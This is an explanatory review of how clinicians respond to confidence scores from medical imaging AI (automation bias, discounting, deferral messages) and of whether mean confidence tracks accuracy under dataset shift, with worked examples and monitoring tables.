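*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) tested five medical experts on images of blood cells. Even when shown uncertainty scores, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The sample is small, and the count appears to combine two situations. Agreeing with a wrong prediction despite high uncertainty suggests that the expert ignored the score, but a low uncertainty score encourages agreement.

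In an older and much larger experiment, *Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues gave clinicians one of three kinds of output to help with skin lesions. The systematic review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* lists these as a probability for each diagnosis, a single probability of malignancy, and images of similar lesions. Probabilities for each diagnosis worked better than similar images. According to HealthExec, the 302 participants came from 41 countries, 169 were board-certified dermatologists, and the least experienced benefited most.

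When there are several possible diagnoses, a list of probabilities is more useful than a single confidence value. If a model is 55% confident that a growth is a harmless mole, the other 45% could be for melanoma or for another harmless growth, and the clinician should respond differently to each.

### Following confident errors

Tschandl and colleagues also found that faulty AI misled clinicians at every level of experience. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a similar result from Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI rating was correct but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

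Training seems to help clinicians avoid following wrong AI estimates. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 residents made 300 evaluations of breast images using AI risk estimates. Advanced residents' odds of following a wrong estimate were 0.09 times those of early-stage residents. If early-stage residents followed half of the wrong estimates, for example, advanced residents would follow about 8%.

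People may give too much weight to advice regardless of its source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites Gaube and colleagues, who had humans write all the advice but told some clinicians that it came from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

These experiments show how much harm wrong advice can do, but they don't isolate the effect of a confidence value. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* comes closer, reporting that clinicians overrode only 1.7% of predictions with 90% to 99% confidence. It presents this as evidence that well-calibrated scores increase trust, but a low override rate can also mean that clinicians are leaving errors in place. If radiologists overrode 1.7% of the 300 predictions above 0.90 in the example week, they would change about 5 answers. Even if all 5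 changes were correct, 13 of the 18 errors would remain.

A clinician's own confidence is a poor safeguard against wrong AI suggestions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They felt somewhat more confident with the AI than without it, though the difference fell just short of significance at the 5% level. Their confidence did not track whether the AI was right. The developers plan to have future versions show how certain the model is.

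### Discounting useful predictions

Clinicians can also ignore correct advice from an AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists rarely changed their minds. When they were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 86% of cases (487 of 569).

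By those counts, the AI's advice corrected 139 wrong answers and made 82 correct ones wrong, a net gain of only 57 correct answers. The dermatologists missed more than 1,200 possible corrections. These figures cover AI advice as a whole, so they don't show whether a confidence value would have helped the dermatologists decide when to change their answers.

A low confidence value can worsen discounting if clinicians take it to mean that the prediction is worthless. In the example week, predictions with a confidence from 0.70 to 0.80 were right 70% of the time, so a radiologist who is unsure about one of these images has good reason to consider the model's answer.

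*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) suggests that low-confidence predictions can be useful to specialists. Its four randomised reading tasks, which included deciding whether a tumour started in the lung or spread there, covered 658 cases. AI assistance raised accuracy at every level of model confidence, and the gain appears to have been largest in cases the confidence score marked as difficult. Of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, 477 changed from wrong to right and 460 ended up wrong, either because the pathologist stayed with an error or because the AI introduced one.

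A hospital that hides all low-confidence predictions might lose some of the model's most useful advice, but only if the model is right often enough on hard cases. A stronger model's low-confidence predictions can therefore be worth showing even when a weaker model's should be withheld.

### Reading less carefully what a band marks as safe

A reassuring label could make a clinician less attentive even when it doesn't change any particular judgement. This could do considerable harm because high-confidence bands contain so many cases. Suppose a radiologist reads every case in the example week and, without labels, catches 80% of the errors both below 0.80 and above 0.90. Suppose also that labels raise this to 95% below 0.80 but lower it to 50% above 0.90.

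| Confidence | Errors | Caught without labels | Caught with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 24 | 19.2 | 22.8 |
| Above 0.90 | 18 | 14.4 | 9.0 |
| Total | 42 | 33.6 | 31.8 |

The labels would make the overall result slightly worse, even though they improved the reading of the low-confidence images. A study that examined only those images would report that the labels helped.

There is little direct evidence that high confidence scores make clinicians less attentive. Rezaeian and colleagues found that high confidence did not shorten reading time, which is mildly reassuring, but clinicians can pay less attention without reading faster. The Swedish MASAI trial is more reassuring for mammography, because interval cancers did not increase when most mammograms had one reader instead of two. If low risk scores did make readers less careful, the system's other benefits offset the harm.

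A hospital could test whether a high-confidence label makes radiologists miss more errors by adding past cases with known errors to the high-confidence band and comparing how many errors radiologists catch with and without the label. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 65% would take roughly 140 readings of such cases in each group, at the 5% significance level with 80% power. The hospital would also have to keep the test cases out of real patients' records.

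### What lay participants learn from confidence scores

Experiments with members of the public are larger or better controlled than many clinical ones, but their participants have no medical training and usually little at stake. These experiments are better evidence about how people interpret numbers in general than about how radiologists work.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered once, saw information from a model, and then gave a final answer. Some were also told how many times out of 10 the model was correct for similar people. They relied on the model more when its confidence was above 80%, while the other participants relied on it about equally at every confidence level.

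However, their final answers were no more accurate. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. They were no better than the model even when its confidence was low, so learning when to doubt it did not help them give better answers. A review band has the same limit if radiologists are no more accurate than the model on low-confidence images.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied whether people can learn to correct a miscalibrated confidence score. Their 200 online participants watched coloured dots for one second, saw an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots, and decided whether the AI was right. Both colours had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. Participants got feedback after each of 50 trials.

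| AI's confidence scores | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to compensate for scores that were too high or too low, but 44% of those with reversed scores never learned to do much better than chance. Li and Steyvers described this learning with a formula that relates the reported confidence c to the accuracy v that a person believes it stands for:

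log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to the score. A person with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the score literally. At the start, participants averaged b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, although w varied widely between people. A participant with those average values would find low scores too reassuring, reading 50% as 65% and 60% as 71%, but would read 92% almost literally, as 91%.

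After each trial, b and w change in proportion to the difference between the outcome and v. With those averages as starting values and an illustrative learning rate of 0.1, one wrong answer at 90% confidence lowers the perceived accuracy of such answers from 89% to 83%, while one right answer raises it only to 90%. A few memorable errors could therefore make clinicians distrust a model that is performing as expected.

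Hospitals give radiologists much poorer feedback than this experiment did, because confirmed diagnoses often arrive late or never. The cases radiologists see can also be unrepresentative. In the example week, a radiologist who sees only the 60 images below 0.80 would find the model wrong 40% of the time, although its overall error rate is 12.5%. Hospitals could correct this impression by showing radiologists the model's accuracy in every confidence band after each audit.

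Park and colleagues tested their shift-based score on 192 members of the public, using imaginary skin, lung-sound and movement tests. Participants trusted results more when the score was high and less when it was low. The score also affected their willingness to make medical decisions. The study didn't measure whether those decisions were correct, so it doesn't show that lay people benefit from such a score.

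### Cases marked as deferred

A hospital that sends a low-confidence case to a radiologist has to decide what to tell the radiologist about it. Simulations of deferral, such as those for Google's CoDoC, usually assume that clinicians read the case as if no AI were involved. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients.

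Each clinician assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or a combination. They assessed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, a random half of the clinicians saw the AI's scores for all three conditions. The rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were probably harmful. Before starting, they had to confirm that this message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

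The results cover the conditions the AI scored incorrectly, plus a few it scored correctly that the researchers withheld to make the deferral imperfect.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, when the condition was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, when the condition was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |

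Withholding wrong scores prevented the extra unnecessary treatment, but of 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians still missed 11 more after a deferral message than without AI. They may have taken the missing score as a sign that the condition was unlikely, or the scores for the other conditions may have distracted them. Both explanations are more plausible for a patient with several possible diagnoses than for a single question about effusion.

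Experience with AI may reduce the problem. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice but by only 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group included more physicians and older clinicians.

The experiment's deferral rule was unrealistically good because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. About 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. In the example week, only 40% of the predictions below 0.80 were wrong, so a hospital that hid them would withhold more correct predictions than incorrect ones.

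In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) examined whether the reviewer should see the model's prediction. They asked 198 members of the public to look for animals in 80 wildlife photographs that a model had deferred. Each photograph came with a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, both or neither. The "prediction shown" figures below are calculated from the published averages.

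| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% correct | about 56.4% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% correct | about 58.9% |

Participants did best when they were told that the model had deferred but were not shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message made participants concentrate harder on difficult photographs, but they did not measure time or effort.

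The harm from showing the prediction depends on how often it is right. Without a deferral message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. If the model is right on a share x of the deferred images, showing predictions helps when

5.1x > 8.7(1 − x), or x > 0.63

The experiment used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, so showing them reduced accuracy. In the example week, predictions below 0.80 were right 60% of the time, close to the break-even point. Those from 0.70 to 0.80 were right 70% of the time, so they would be worth showing if radiologists reacted the same way. Radiologists may react differently, and Bondi and colleagues warn that their results are unlikely to hold for every task or level of expertise. A hospital could measure the two effects on its own radiologists to calculate its own break-even point.

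A deferral queue also has a different mix of cases from ordinary work. If 20% of all X-rays show an effusion but 45% of those in the queue do, a finding that multiplies the odds by 4 raises the chance of effusion to 50% in ordinary work and 77% in the queue. A radiologist who doesn't adjust will call too few effusions in the queue, and one who gets used to the queue may call too many elsewhere. Neither Bondi and colleagues nor Jabbour and colleagues varied the share of hard cases to test this. Jabbour and colleagues did find that clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they worked without AI (1.17).

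### Display confidence or use it only for routing

Supporters of displaying confidence scores argue that clinicians can't weigh a prediction properly without knowing how reliable it is. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends showing confidence levels and explanations so that clinicians evaluate an output instead of passively accepting it. It also proposes that they explicitly confirm an AI recommendation before it enters the medical record. *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared several interface designs, found that users who saw the AI's confidence followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

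Using confidence scores only to select images for review, without displaying them, requires less of both the model and the clinician. If a hospital reviews a fixed number of images, the scores only need to rank errors ahead of correct predictions, whereas a percentage shown on the screen also has to be calibrated. If a new scanner makes the model overconfident, every displayed value becomes misleading, but the ranking may still be useful. A radiologist who never sees the model's prediction also can't be misled by it when it is wrong.

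Hidden routing still influences radiologists somewhat, because they will soon work out that a special queue contains the difficult cases. The hospital can weaken this signal by mixing in randomly chosen images that it would otherwise release. In the example week, adding 20 of these to the 60 low-confidence images would lower the share of model errors in the queue from 40% to about 32%. The added images can also count towards the random sample of released cases needed for a labelled audit.

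When a hospital displays a prediction, the radiologist can record an answer before seeing it. This takes more time and may make radiologists as stubborn as the dermatologists, who kept most of their correct answers but rejected most useful corrections. But it gives the hospital a record of the first answer, the displayed confidence and the final answer. Once the diagnosis is known, staff can count how many answers in each confidence band changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong, and stop displaying predictions in any band where the second count is higher.

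## Whether mean confidence falls when accuracy falls

A weekly chart of mean confidence works as a warning only if the mean falls when accuracy falls and otherwise stays level. Testing this requires confirmed diagnoses from before and after a change, so most of the evidence comes from archived images rather than live clinical use.

### Two hospitals with different scanners

The most favourable result comes from pathology. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested PathGen-CLIP, a program that labels small patches of tissue slides as tumour or normal. The reference slides came from three hospitals with the same type of scanner. Two other hospitals, called A and B here, used different scanners and stains.

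Guan and Zhou tracked how far the tumour probability p was from the cut-off on average:

index = 2 × average of |p − 0.5|

The index is 0 if every p is 0.5, and 1 if every p is 0 or 1. For two classes and a cut-off of 0.5, |p − 0.5| is the confidence minus 0.5, so the index equals 2 × mean confidence − 1. The effusion classifier's mean confidence of 0.91 corresponds to an index of 0.82.

| Compared with the reference | Hospital A | Hospital B |
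|---|---|---|
| Index | down 0.05 to 0.06 | up 0.09 to 0.12 |
| Mean confidence (converted) | down 0.025 to 0.03 | up 0.045 to 0.06 |
| AUC | down 0.23 to 0.25 | up 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Difference in images, relative to normal variation | about 130 times | about 270 times |

At hospital A, the probabilities for tumour and normal patches overlapped around 0.5, so confidence fell and the model ranked patches much less well. At hospital B, the probabilities for the two groups stayed apart. The last row shows the Mahalanobis distance, one of four measures of change in the images. All four would have raised an alarm at both hospitals, and the Mahalanobis distance was twice as large at hospital B, where performance held up. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which includes chest X-rays from the emergence of COVID-19, likewise found that performance did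 not reliably indicate whether the images had changed.

Mean confidence moved in the same direction as accuracy at both hospitals, but the size of the change was a poor guide to how much accuracy was lost. Suppose the AUC at hospital A fell from 0.90 to 0.66 and the scores in each class followed bell curves of equal width. The best possible accuracy on balanced classes would then fall from about 82% to 61%, but subtracting the fall in mean confidence from the old accuracy would give about 79%. The effusion hospital's weekly chart would flag a fall of 0.025 to 0.03 in 88% to 98% of weeks, but staff who read it as a three-point loss of accuracy might not respond urgently.

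Two hospitals are also a very small sample. If confidence had moved up or down at random, it would have moved in the same direction as the AUC at both hospitals a quarter of the time. Guan and Zhou tested 20 batches of 5,000 patches per hospital, but these came from 34,904 patches at A and 85,054 at B, so the batches overlapped. The agreement between batches shows that sampling noise was small, but not whether confidence would follow the AUC at a third hospital.

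Every batch also had equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, which kept prevalence fixed in a way a hospital can't. If only 5% of patches contained tumours, mean confidence would mostly reflect the normal patches and might hardly change when the model began to miss tumours.

### Estimates from three chest X-ray collections

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test with more mixed results in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. They trained separate models to detect pleural effusion, an enlarged heart and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) on each of three public X-ray collections. They tested each of the nine models on held-out images from its own collection and on images from the other two.

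They also extended two existing methods, difference of confidences (DoC) and counting above a cut-off (ATC), to estimate the full confusion matrix (the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives). For ATC, the developer chooses one cut-off for positive predictions and another for negative ones. In the example week, 45 of the 60 positive predictions (75%) and 305 of the 340 negative ones (89.7%) were right, so the positive cut-off is the confidence that 75% of positive predictions exceed, and the negative cut-off is the confidence that 89.7% of negative predictions exceed.

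Suppose the model makes 90 positive and 310 negative predictions in a later week, with 70% and 90% of them above their cut-offs. The estimates are:

- true positives: 90 × 0.70 = 63
- false positives: 90 − 63 = 27
- true negatives: 310 × 0.90 = 279
- false negatives: 310 − 279 = 31

Estimated accuracy is (63 + 279)/400, or 0.855, and estimated sensitivity is 63/(63 + 31), or 0.67. The hospital can calculate any other measure based on these four counts in the same way.

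The estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on familiar images and 5 points on images from another collection. A hospital can't rely on an estimate with that larger error to notice a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%.

Plain mean confidence estimated accuracy on new collections about as well as the other methods did, but it was considerably worse at estimating sensitivity and failed badly at estimating positive predictive value. Flühmann and colleagues link these failures to poor calibration, although temperature scaling gave no conclusive improvement in their preliminary tests. The version of ATC with two cut-offs gave the best estimates overall.

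### An artificial marker and a change in prevalence

Differences between X-ray collections have many causes, so Flühmann and colleagues also created two shifts of known kinds. For the first, they added white bars to the sides of X-rays and trained an effusion model on images in which the bars matched the diagnosis 80% of the time. The model learned to use the bars as a clue. They then varied the share of matching images in the test sets from 0% to 100% while keeping the share of effusions constant.

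As matching images became rarer, performance fell and the estimates fell too, but not far enough. When matching images became more common than in the reference set, the estimates were too low. An example with invented figures shows how both errors can arise. Suppose the model's confidence and accuracy are both 0.92 on matching images, but on the others its confidence is 0.75 and its accuracy is 0.60.

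| Matching images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy estimated by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 80% (reference) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Mean confidence falls by 11 points between the second and third rows, while accuracy falls by 20. The drop in mean confidence would certainly trigger an alarm on a monitoring chart. As an estimate of accuracy, though, mean confidence would still be nine points too high, because the model is most overconfident on the images that have become more common.

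For the second shift, Flühmann and colleagues varied the share of patients with an effusion, originally 38%, from 5% to 95%. Every method failed on some measures. The simple versions of ATC and DoC did well on sensitivity, specificity and AUC, which don't change under pure prevalence shift, but poorly on predictive values. The confusion-matrix versions did worse on measures that don't depend on prevalence and better on those that do, though their errors there were still large.

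In the example week, the effusion classifier found 45 of 80 effusions and correctly cleared 305 of 320 other patients. If prevalence doubles from 20% to 40% on the heart-failure ward and those rates stay the same, 400 images give 90 true positives, 70 missed effusions, 229 true negatives and 11 false alarms. An estimator that assumes the old accuracy for each predicted class, 75% for positive predictions and 89.7% for negative ones, therefore gets every measure wrong.

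| Measure | Original prevalence | Ward, actual | Ward, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.875 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Estimated sensitivity rises by 15 points, although actual sensitivity hasn't changed. If positive and negative predictions keep their mean confidences of 0.70 and 0.947, respectively, the overall mean falls from 0.91 to about 0.885. This drop is a useful warning, but accuracy has fallen three times as far.

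### Confident errors on unfamiliar images

Mean confidence can also stay high on images that the model can't classify. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways to measure uncertainty as test data moved away from training data. In one test, networks trained to read handwritten digits received images that contained no digits, and most methods still gave high confidence. A network with ten possible answers has to choose one of them, and the formula that turns its raw scores into probabilities doesn't account for whether any of them fits. An effusion classifier has the same limitation when it receives an X-ray of a knee.

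Ovadia and colleagues tested less extreme changes by applying 80 combinations of distortion type and strength to ordinary photographs. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling kept calibration error low under mild distortion but not under strong distortion. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks worked better, and averaging five gave most of the improvement.

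Hekler and colleagues tested networks on familiar photographs and then on a newly collected set of similar ones. On the new set, calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for three recent, underconfident types of network and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for older networks.

Even when calibration improves after a shift, confidence still tends to rise relative to accuracy, so a monitor that tracks mean confidence would understate the decline in accuracy. Suppose an underconfident model has an accuracy of 0.86 and a mean confidence of 0.77. After a shift, accuracy falls to 0.76 and mean confidence to 0.70. The gap has narrowed from nine points to six, so calibration has improved, but mean confidence has fallen by seven points and accuracy by ten.

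Convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image with small filters, were better calibrated than both generations of transformers on all four biomedical datasets that Hekler and colleagues tested. A hospital therefore can't assume that a newer type of network will be better calibrated on medical images.

Roschewitz and colleagues' results are more directly encouraging, because four of their eight tasks were medical and involved real changes of scanner, hospital or tissue stain. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. In a further test, the researchers attributed this to the earlier training rather than the size of the network. Averaging three models improved calibration under shift further, especially when each model was calibrated before averaging.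 Calibrating after averaging usually gave better results on familiar images, so a developer has to decide whether performance on familiar or shifted images matters more.

Zhang and colleagues show how a model can make wrong predictions with high confidence at another hospital. When they moved their two networks from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR, the AUC for pneumothorax fell by 8 points for one and 12.5 for the other. Mean confidence on the wrong predictions was 0.83 and 0.79. They then used heat maps to see which parts of the image most influenced confident predictions. In the network with the larger fall in AUC, 15 of 18 confident true positives and all 8 confident false positives depended mainly on the upper right lung.

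Zhang and colleagues suspect that this network had learned where pneumothorax tends to appear in CheXpert, a dataset in which many cases follow the placement of a catheter on the right side. An image from another hospital can match that pattern and get a high p even if the lung is normal. They describe the heat maps as only suggestive, and the number of images is small.

The ECE for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR was nevertheless low, at 0.02 and 0.05. This can happen because pneumothorax is comparatively rare, so correct negative predictions can dominate the average. Mean confidence can hide failures on rare diseases in the same way. If 3% of patients have a disease and a model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%, accuracy falls by only 0.9 percentage points. Even if mean confidence fell by the same amount, the effusion hospital's weekly chart would flag the drop in only about 7% of weeks.

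### A new meaning for the same image

Under concept shift, mean confidence can't change if the inputs stay the same. Suppose 20 of the 400 weekly X-rays show only a trace of fluid and the classifier labels them all negative. If the radiology department starts counting a trace as an effusion, accuracy falls from 0.875 to 0.825, but mean confidence and every estimate based on the scores stay the same.

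Treatment can also change what an image implies about a patient's outcome. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained to predict death from COVID-19 before vaccines existed. The model would greatly overestimate the risk once vaccination became common. Unless its inputs include vaccination status, patients with the same inputs now die less often than they did in the training data.

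Accuracy could even rise in such a case. For example, a model might predict a risk of 0.30 for 300 patients and 0.60 for another 100, with both predictions calibrated before vaccination. After vaccination, the true risks fall to 0.10 and 0.25, respectively.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Prediction | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 300 | survives | 70% | 90% |
| 0.60 | 100 | dies | 60% | 25% |
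| All | 400 | | 67.5% | 73.75% |

Mean confidence is 0.675 in both periods. The model now overestimates the risk for all 400 patients and is wrong about three-quarters of those it predicts will die, yet its overall accuracy has improved. Measuring accuracy alone would miss the problem, so an audit also has to compare predicted risks with outcomes.

### A changed mix of patients

Mean confidence can fall even when the model works as well as before for every kind of patient. For example, if the effusion classifier is less confident about inpatients than about outpatients and the hospital closes some of its outpatient clinics, mean confidence can fall because inpatients make up a larger share of the cases.

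| | Share before | Share after | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatients | 40% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Outpatients | 60% | 30% | 0.95 | 0.925 |

Before the change, mean confidence is 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.91. Afterwards it is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.88. The weekly chart would flag this drop about 98% of the time, although neither group's confidence or accuracy has changed.

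This is a false alarm only if the hospital wants to know whether the model has deteriorated. It hasn't, so retraining it to fix a fault would waste time. But overall accuracy has fallen from 0.875 to about 0.84, so radiologists should expect more errors per 100 images.

The hospital can separate the two by giving each group its reference share, whatever its share this week:

adjusted mean = 0.40 × (inpatient mean) + 0.60 × (outpatient mean)

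Here the adjusted mean is still 0.91, so the whole fall comes from the mix of patients.

A change in patient mix can also hide a real decline in confidence. Suppose confidence falls to 0.80 for inpatients and 0.93 for outpatients, while the inpatient share falls from 40% to 15%. The ordinary mean is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.93, which is still 0.91, so the chart shows no change. The adjusted mean is a little noisier because the week has only 60 inpatients, but at 0.878 it still falls below its lower limit of about 0.888. *TRIAGE*, which sets out standards for evaluating clinical AI, warns that stable overall figures can conceal drift in vulnerable groups. It recommends tracking confidence when diagnoses arrive late, combined with regular validation on new patients.

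Adjustment works only for groups that the hospital records. If inpatients become sicker on average, the model's mean confidence for them may fall, and the adjusted mean will fall too, even if the model is as accurate as before on patients of equal severity.

### Equipment that moves the scores

The mean score can depend on the mix of machines as well as patients. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* compared a program's cancer scores on mammograms from three manufacturers' machines. After adjustment for age, breast density and other differences between the women, the mean score was 6.4 on Philips machines, 15.8 on GE and 16.6 on Siemens. Cancers found at screening also scored significantly lower on Philips machines than on the other two.

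Suppose a hospital converted these scores, which aren't probabilities, to p by the same formula for every machine and then replaced its Siemens machines with Philips ones. Mean confidence would probably rise, because most women have a low p and a lower p means more confidence in "no cancer". At a fixed cut-off, the program would probably also miss more cancers, and a chart with only a lower limit on mean confidence would give no warning of this.

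Scores can also move the other way. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a regional screening programme in the UK where the AI recalled 48.3% of women for further tests at the manufacturer's threshold. Local calibration cut this to 13.0%, and a software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled it. If the program's outputs were probabilities, a general rise from low values towards 0.5 would lower mean confidence. The share of women recalled is a simpler signal, and staff can see the extra work directly from it.

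### Logs from working hospitals

Few hospitals have published logs of both a model's confidence and its accuracy over months. The closest examples from 2025 and 2026 lack at least one of the two. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* says that hospitals often rely on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm, which are hard to turn into a continuous series.

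The Mayo Clinic has one of the more detailed monitoring programmes. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 of the clinic's own imaging algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff track the number of runs, technical failures, changes in scanner settings and patients, and user feedback. Most of the algorithms outline organs or process images, so they produce no diagnosis that could be given a confidence score.

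Their log does record a failure that mean confidence can't show. Two algorithms' weekly runs dropped to zero, in one case because someone had changed the description of a type of MRI scan and the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. With no predictions, there is no mean confidence to plot. If images from only one scanner had stopped arriving, mean confidence on the rest might have looked normal.

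Clalit Health Services caught a slower change in one of the 48 inputs to the model it uses to choose patients for nursing follow-up. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), the input began to drift after a change of test kit in March 2023. After 18 months, the drift had changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 point for about 1%. Changes this small and rare would probably be indistinguishable from normal variation in a weekly mean. Clalit found the drift because it monitored the input itself. The published account doesn't report whether accuracy fell.

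*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* covers 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Its monitoring method, which doesn't need diagnoses as labels, detected shifts related to patient demographics, type of hospital, source of admission and laboratory tests. Updating the models after such shifts improved their performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. These results support monitoring without labels, but not monitoring mean confidence in particular.

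The live test of Google's mammography system comes closest to recording confidence and accuracy together, though it tracked recall rates instead of confidence. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports an AUC of 0.98 both in past cases and in live use. In about the first two weeks, however, the AI recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. New thresholds lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. Because the model still ranked mammograms well, a study that checked its monitor only against AUC, as Guan and Zhou did, would have counted this period as normal. The recall rates also varied a lot from week to week, which makes drift hard to recognise when cancer is rare.

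A useful joint log of accuracy and mean confidence takes a long time to build. Suppose the effusion classifier's true accuracy varies by about one percentage point from month to month and mean confidence moves exactly with it. If the hospital labels 250 images a month, each accuracy figure has a standard error of 2.1 points. That noise would reduce the observed correlation from 1 to about 0.4, and the hospital would need about 44 months of data for an 80% chance of detecting the relationship at the 5% level. A year would be enough if it labelled every image. Hospitals could also detect the relationship sooner by pooling their records, particularly from sites where a new scanner or a change in patients had caused a large shift.

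### Shifts and the checks that detect them

A chart of the average model output will generally detect no more changes than a test on the full set of outputs. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, such a test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of women among chest X-ray patients. A hospital therefore needs a different check for many changes.

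| Change | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Check that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner, with images that look ambiguous to the model | falls | falls, often further | test on image features, then a labelled audit |
| New scanner or site, with images that match a misleading pattern | may stay level or rise | falls | labelled audit that includes high-confidence cases |
| New scanner that doesn't impair the model | may stay level or rise | stays level | test on image features shows the change, and a labelled audit shows that it is harmless |
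| Equipment or software that moves the scores | rises or falls | may fall at the old cut-off, even if AUC holds | share of positive predictions for each machine and version |
| Prevalence shift | may rise or fall | may rise or fall by a different amount | test on model outputs, with an estimate of the new prevalence |
| Concept shift with unchanged inputs | stays level | usually falls, but can rise | labelled audit that uses the new definition and compares predicted risks with outcomes |
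| Different mix of patients | moves towards the mean of the growing group | changes overall but not within groups | mean confidence by group, adjusted to the reference mix |
| Images no longer reach the model | has no value, or covers only the remaining images | can't be measured for the missing images | number of predictions for each scanner |
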